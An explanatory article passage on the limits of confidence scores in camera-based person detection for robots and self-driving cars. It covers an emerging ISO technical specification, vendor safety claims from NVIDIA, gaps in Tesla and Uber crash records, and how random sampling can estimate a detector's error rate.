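"TS" stands for technical specification, a document with a lower status than a full international standard. Standards bodies often publish one when a subject is still developing. NVIDIA, which says it leads the work on ISO/IEC TS 22440, calls it "an emerging standard". Designers shouldn't assume that a confidence score of 0.99 satisfies any of these documents, because the score alone doesn't measure how often the device fails to detect a person.

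One type of camera-based protective device avoids part of this problem. The camera is aimed at a fixed pattern, and the machine may run only while the pattern is visible. The machine therefore stops if a person blocks the pattern, the lens gets dirty or the lamp fails. A learned person detector, by contrast, usually lets the machine run if it detects nobody. The fixed pattern is safer in this respect but less flexible, because the machine also stops when a harmless cardboard box blocks the view.

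NVIDIA describes Halos for Robotics, its hardware and software platform, as a "full-stack" safety system for robots. The company says the main chip has over 22,000 safety mechanisms and that outside assessors have confirmed compliance with safety standards. Humanoid robot maker Agility plans to use the platform in its system for detecting people.

These are a vendor's claims, and many of them concern faults in the computer, such as damaged memory or an interrupted signal. Protection against such faults is necessary, but it doesn't make a detector's scores accurate. A processor can calculate everything correctly while the network gives a coat on a hook a score of 0.95 for "person", or fails to report a person crouching behind a box. NVIDIA also offers software that extends the robot's view with fixed cameras around the workplace. These could show a person the robot's own camera can't see,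 but their value depends on how often they miss people too.

### What the records leave out

Investigations of crashes start with failures, so they can't show how often a system works well. Nine crashes don't give a crash rate without the distance driven under similar conditions. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help but wouldn't show how much of that driving took place in glare or fog. NHTSA also says that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes.

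A long record without a serious crash can be misleading. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the fatal crash. A fault that causes a crash once in 50,000 trips on average has a 37% chance of causing none in that many trips.

Records of minor crashes can be hard to interpret too. In the 18 months before Tempe, Uber's test vehicles were in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves. In 25 of them, another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. Unnecessary braking can cause such crashes, which would help explain Uber's concern about false alarms, but the count doesn't show how many of the 25 had that cause.

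When a confidence gate prevents an error, the record may show only that the robot paused. Someone has to check whether it was about to pick up the wrong mug or had paused over the right one. False confidence can be just as hard to find in a company's records, because a robot that lifts the wrong mug may log a success.

A company could have a person check a random sample of pauses to measure how often the gate stops the robot unnecessarily, and a random sample of actions to estimate selective risk. If the person checked 1,000 random actions and found no wrong objects, the company could be about 95% confident that the true error rate was below 0.3% under those conditions. A robot that makes 10,000 picks a day could still pick up the wrong object almost 30 times a day.
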